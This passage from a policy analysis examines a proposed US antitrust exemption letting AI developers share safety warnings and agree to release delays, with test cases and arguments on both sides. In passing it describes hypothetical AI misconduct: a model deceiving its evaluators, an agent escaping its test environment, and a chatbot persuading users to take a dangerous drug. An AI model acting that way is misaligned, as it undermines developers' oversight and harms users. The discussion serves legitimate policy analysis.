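4. *Loss of oversight.* AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, an evaluator or a government to monitor, contain or shut it down, including through deception.
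5. *Self-improvement.* AI improves AI without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four.
6. *Unauthorized access.* AI is vulnerable to intruders or distillers who could bring about any of the first five, or who work for one of the four countries.

The *information exemption* lets companies exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, for example by testing for it or preventing it. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so A could lend B the researchers who found a problem.

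The *delay exemption* lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need permission or a reply, so they could start the delay as soon as they send the notice, even on a weekend.

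A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. If B gave A's warning to its pricing team, B would lose the exemption, but A would apparently keep it because this condition applies only to recipients.

Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release, describes the bill as tracking the 2015 cybersecurity sharing act. The differences are larger than that suggests:

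| | 2015 act | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the information and the danger | An indicator must be "necessary" to describe or identify a threat | The information must relate to a covered risk |
| Commercial information that the exemption excludes by name | Prices, costs, customer lists and plans for future competition | Prices and costs |
| Agreements to delay a product | Not mentioned | Exempt after notice |
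| Who must prove that the exemption applies | The act does not specify | The company that claims it |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

The second row could matter a great deal because the bill does not exclude plans for future competition. Even a release date could qualify if A proved that it shared the date only for safety. The bill relies mainly on a message's purpose to keep commercial details out, whereas the 2015 act also restricts the content.

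The bill also states that the information exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization or boycotts. That list applies only to the information exemption, although Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary, presents these practices as staying illegal without that limit. A delay agreement that let only A sell to businesses could therefore lose protection only because of its purpose, which is harder to judge than whether it divides a market.

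### The three test cases under the bill

The *evaluation result* plainly concerns a covered risk, because a model that greatly helps a novice plan a biological weapon could help someone develop one. A could send B and C the test and the score. It could probably also send the model's stage of training, if it could prove that it meant to help them judge how soon they might face the same danger. A note written at the time would help prove this. A release date would be much harder to justify, and including one might lead a court to doubt the purpose of the whole message.

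The *incident* fits the fourth risk, since an agent that leaves its test environment has reduced A's ability to contain it. The bill covers the potential for harm, so A could also report an agent that nearly escaped. But the bill would not cover some serious incidents. If a chatbot persuaded several users to take a dangerous drug, A could not easily connect that to any of the six risks.

The *misalignment finding* also fits the fourth risk, and much better than it fits the 2015 act. The definition mentions both evaluators and deceptive activity, and A's model deceived the people evaluating it. A would still have to show that such deception could "substantially" reduce oversight. Deceiving evaluators in one test might not be enough, but a common training method that teaches models to hide their aims probably would be.

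The outcome is less clear when a misaligned model hides nothing. Suppose a training method makes models flatter users, or openly pursue a goal that their developer did not choose, and staff can easily correct them. A could argue that the fault might grow into something worse, but a court might want more than speculation. This is a weakness because early warnings are the most useful, and when A first notices strange behavior, it may not know which kind of fault it has found.

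If all three developers then wanted to stop using the faulty method together, they could use the delay exemption, which covers limits on training. That would solve a problem the joint-research statute leaves open. They would have to send the notice before stopping.

The same exemption could help against adversarial distillation. If A, B and C agreed to ban every account on a shared list, the information exemption might not protect them, because the ban could look like a boycott. They might instead notify the Justice Department of an agreement to limit the "use" of their models.

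### Mixed motives

Developers often have commercial reasons for actions that also improve safety. The bill addresses this by treating a purpose as exclusive if no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action has another purpose. It is unclear how a court would measure that.

Distillation, the case the bill's sponsors talk about most, shows the difficulty. According to their one-page summary, Anthropic caught Chinese developers using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has a national security reason to warn its rivals about those accounts, but it also wants to stop competitors from copying its product. If a commercial motive were enough to rule out the exemption, the bill would not cover that warning.

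A better reading considers the purpose of the message rather than what its sender hopes to gain. A warning that deals only with how to detect distillers has one purpose, even if it also protects revenue. This reading works well for information because a court can examine why each part of a message is there.

It works less well for a delay. Suppose B needs four weeks to add safeguards and C needs six, and they agree that neither will release a model for six weeks. B's last two weeks of waiting don't make its own model safer, but without them C might rush. A court could treat those two weeks as a concession needed to reach a safety agreement or as protection for C's sales, and the bill gives little guidance on which to choose.

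### Proving the defense

A company that claims either exemption must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. This affirmative defense depends on what people at the company intended, so a court could rarely end a private suit early, and A might spend millions of dollars even if it won.

The burden of proof is on A for a good reason, since only A knows why it sent the message. But Congress could make an honest defense cheaper. It could tell courts to presume good faith when a developer keeps a record of each exchange and an independent body checks it. Or it could make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim pay the developer's legal costs, as the Research and Production Act does.

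The bill also creates a problem for companies that delay, because it protects their notice from disclosure by letting the notice be used "solely" in cases where the Attorney General seeks an injunction. Read literally, this would stop B from using the notice to defend itself against a private plaintiff. A court would probably read the wording as a limit on the government, but Congress could easily fix it.

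Talks held before the companies send a notice could also create legal risk. If A, B and C discuss a delay, fail to agree and never send a notice, they have not met the condition for the delay exemption. B might then postpone its model for its own reasons and face a lawsuit that cites the failed talks. The information exemption might protect what the companies told each other about the danger, but probably not an offer to wait.

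It is also unclear whether the bill would protect companies from claims under state law. The bill borrows the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state law only as far as it is "consistent with" federal law, and adds that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". The sponsors presumably wanted the exemption to cover stricter state laws, because a company can usually obey both a strict law and a lenient one. But a plaintiff could argue that a state law conflicts with the bill when it forbids something the bill permits, and that the exemption therefore does not cover that law. Unlike the 2015 act, the bill has no clause that expressly overrides state law. It also does not mention consumer-protection claims, which a subscriber might bring over a delayed model.

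A US exemption would not change foreign law, so the European Commission could still treat a joint delay as a restriction by object. A, B and C would have to justify a worldwide delay under European and British law even if every US plaintiff had lost.

### From a 2025 draft to the defense bill

The Law Reform Institute drafted its proposal in 2025, but it is unclear how much of that draft survives in the bill.

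Schiff and Banks first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Their amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, covers nearly the same six risks as their later separate bill but has a narrower delay clause. That clause protects exchanging information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay. A plaintiff could have argued that this protected talking about a delay but not agreeing to one. The separate bill, which they introduced ten days later, expressly lets companies "enter into agreements" and adds the sentence about state law.

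*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The article's wording suggests that the exemption was no longer in the bill by mid-September. Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December, and it is unclear whether anyone was trying to restore the exemption.

The separate bill has not advanced far either. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* shows that the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a companion bill with the same name, has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Judiciary Committee. Neither committee appears to have voted on its version by early December. Both versions will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors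 would have to reintroduce them.

Their prospects in the next Congress are hard to judge. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Schiff will be in the majority, and voters seem to want action on AI. But support for regulating AI companies does not necessarily mean support for exempting them from antitrust law.

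Other federal AI bills have different aims. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. B might learn something about A's models from audits and public reports, but these would not by themselves protect a private warning. It is unclear whether the bill or the broader proposal also contains an antitrust clause.

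### The case for an exemption

Supporters' most practical argument is that an exemption would speed up warnings. Just Security argues that researchers need to contact their counterparts at other companies before hostile actors exploit a weakness, and that the law is not clear enough for in-house lawyers to let them. An exemption would allow A's lawyers to approve whole categories of warning in advance. It would also protect an urgent call between researchers at companies that have no contract, which the Research and Production Act probably does not protect.

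Unlike agency guidance, an exemption would also stop private plaintiffs, at least once a developer had proved its defense. Supporters see the 2015 act as proof that Congress can protect the sharing of security information without protecting cartels, and an article in Lawfare recommends it as a possible model. The act is a good precedent for the information exemption but a weak one for the delay exemption, because it does not mention agreements to hold back a product.

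The bill's supporters include AI safety groups, conservative policy organizations and software trade associations. Google is the only frontier developer the sponsors' press release names, although every member of the Frontier Model Forum might benefit. A Google executive said the bill would help companies work on "much-needed standards and benchmarks" and share information about threats.

Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI makes a different argument, that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is persuasive because it holds whether or not fear of antitrust law is the real obstacle. If it is, companies will share more once Congress protects them. If they still stay silent, something else is clearly stopping them, and lawmakers could then consider requiring disclosure.

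### Objections to exempting information sharing

Critics can reasonably say that this exemption is unnecessary because most warnings are already lawful. Miller and Lehane both think developers already have room to work together on safety. Supporters reply that companies need clarity more than new freedom, but this argument is only partly convincing. The 2015 act lets a lawyer compare a message with a technical definition, while the Schiff-Banks bill would also make the lawyer predict how a court would judge the company's purpose. The bill would be clearest for messages that are obviously about a danger, which are already the safest to send.

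Agency guidance might be a better solution. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey preferred it because technology could make a statute obsolete, and agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. But guidance that can be changed or withdrawn is less attractive to a developer that might be sued four years after sending a warning. Guidance also would not bind the states, and a law firm's alert, *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, reports that information sharing between competitors remains an enforcement priority for them.

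Obsolescence is a fair worry, but the bill defines risks mostly by their consequences, which should change more slowly than the techniques behind them. Congress could also give the exemption an expiry date, as it did in 1998 and 2015. The exemption would need to last longer than the recent extensions of the 2015 act, or companies would hesitate to build an exchange around it.

The danger of abuse is a stronger objection. Rivals could put launch plans into a safety message and claim that B needed them to understand the threat. Supporters can point to the burden of proof and the required internal controls, and a company that shared launch plans without a good reason would probably lose its defense. But customers could challenge the message only if they found out about it. Congress could reduce the risk by excluding plans for future competition, as the 2015 act does, with an exception for facts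 that are necessary to explain a danger. A could still share its model's stage of training if B needed to know the timing to understand the danger, but relevance alone would not be enough.

A private exchange could also help the largest companies at the expense of smaller ones. Just Security replies that the bill would protect small developers too, and that they have fewer ways to collaborate now. This is true, but the bill would not require A to warn D. The information exemption does not permit boycotts, so D could still sue if A, B and C agreed to exclude it, but its claim would be weaker if each had separately chosen not to warn it.

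### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

Officials have mainly criticized the larger request, for permission to slow AI development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* says the exemption Ferguson distrusts would let companies agree to limit development. Law360 also reports that the administration's "moat-digging" complaint concerned the same request. No official appears to have objected publicly to sharing test results or incident data, and in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

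Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption. He said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry", as Godoy reported, and an exemption could then let the companies already in the market stop competing. A supporter could reply that the Schiff-Banks bill contains no new regulation of AI models. But Anthropic's chief executive has asked for both regulation and an exemption, so the objection still applies to the companies' wider aims. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still propose a way to structure safety talks until political leadership improves.

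Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" because of the bill's safeguards. The strongest is the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. A court could stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their defense, or if the Attorney General showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, the Attorney General might argue that a pause by American developers would let a Chinese developer catch up and release a more dangerous model.

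But the Attorney General could not stop a delay just because its harm to customers outweighed its benefit. If A, B and C honestly believed that a two-year pause would slightly reduce the risk of a biological attack, the bill would not require that benefit to justify two years without better models. It also sets no maximum length for a delay and keeps the notices from the public. Felstead's proposal to amend the Research and Production Act is more careful on these points, because it calls for a transparent process, a time limit and review.

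Most experts in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption, but the Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and it did not publish a count. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists distrust an exemption for slowdowns, but weak evidence of their views on an exemption for warnings. One respondent noted that US antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions, and another doubted that Congress could write a coherent one.

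The expert who feared that courts would start weighing safety against competition raised a different problem. If judges could excuse a cartel for serving one social aim, companies would soon ask them to consider many others. That is a good reason for courts not to create an exception themselves, but a weaker objection to a statute. The Supreme Court said in *Alston* that such requests belong in Congress, and Congress can limit an exemption to a few named dangers.

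One respondent wants the government to regulate frontier models before release instead of relying on companies to restrain themselves. This would avoid the antitrust problem and also cover developers that refuse to join an agreement. Supporters of the bill can answer that Congress may take years to pass such a law. In the meantime, a company that pauses alone mostly gives up its place to a competitor, as Anthropic has argued in an essay quoted by Lawfare.

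Just Security gives a modest example of how companies might cooperate. Under the current voluntary arrangement, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Several might be willing to allow more time but fear losing customers to rivals that don't. The bill would let them agree on, say, 90 days. Such an agreement would still restrict output, but for a fixed period and a clear reason, with officials involved throughout.

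Congress could write the delay exemption with cases like this one in mind. It could cap each delay at a few months unless the companies send a new notice with fresh evidence, and require the Justice Department to publish a summary that leaves out dangerous details. It could also allow an injunction when the harm to customers is clearly out of proportion to the risk. Companies could still agree to a short first delay in an emergency, but they would have to justify a long one.

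Congress could also pass the information exemption alone. It does not depend on the delay exemption, and the two have different opponents. The main drawback would be that A, B and C could warn each other about a dangerous training method but could not agree to stop using it without legal risk. For many findings a warning would be enough, because a developer that learns its model could help build a biological weapon has strong reasons to fix it.
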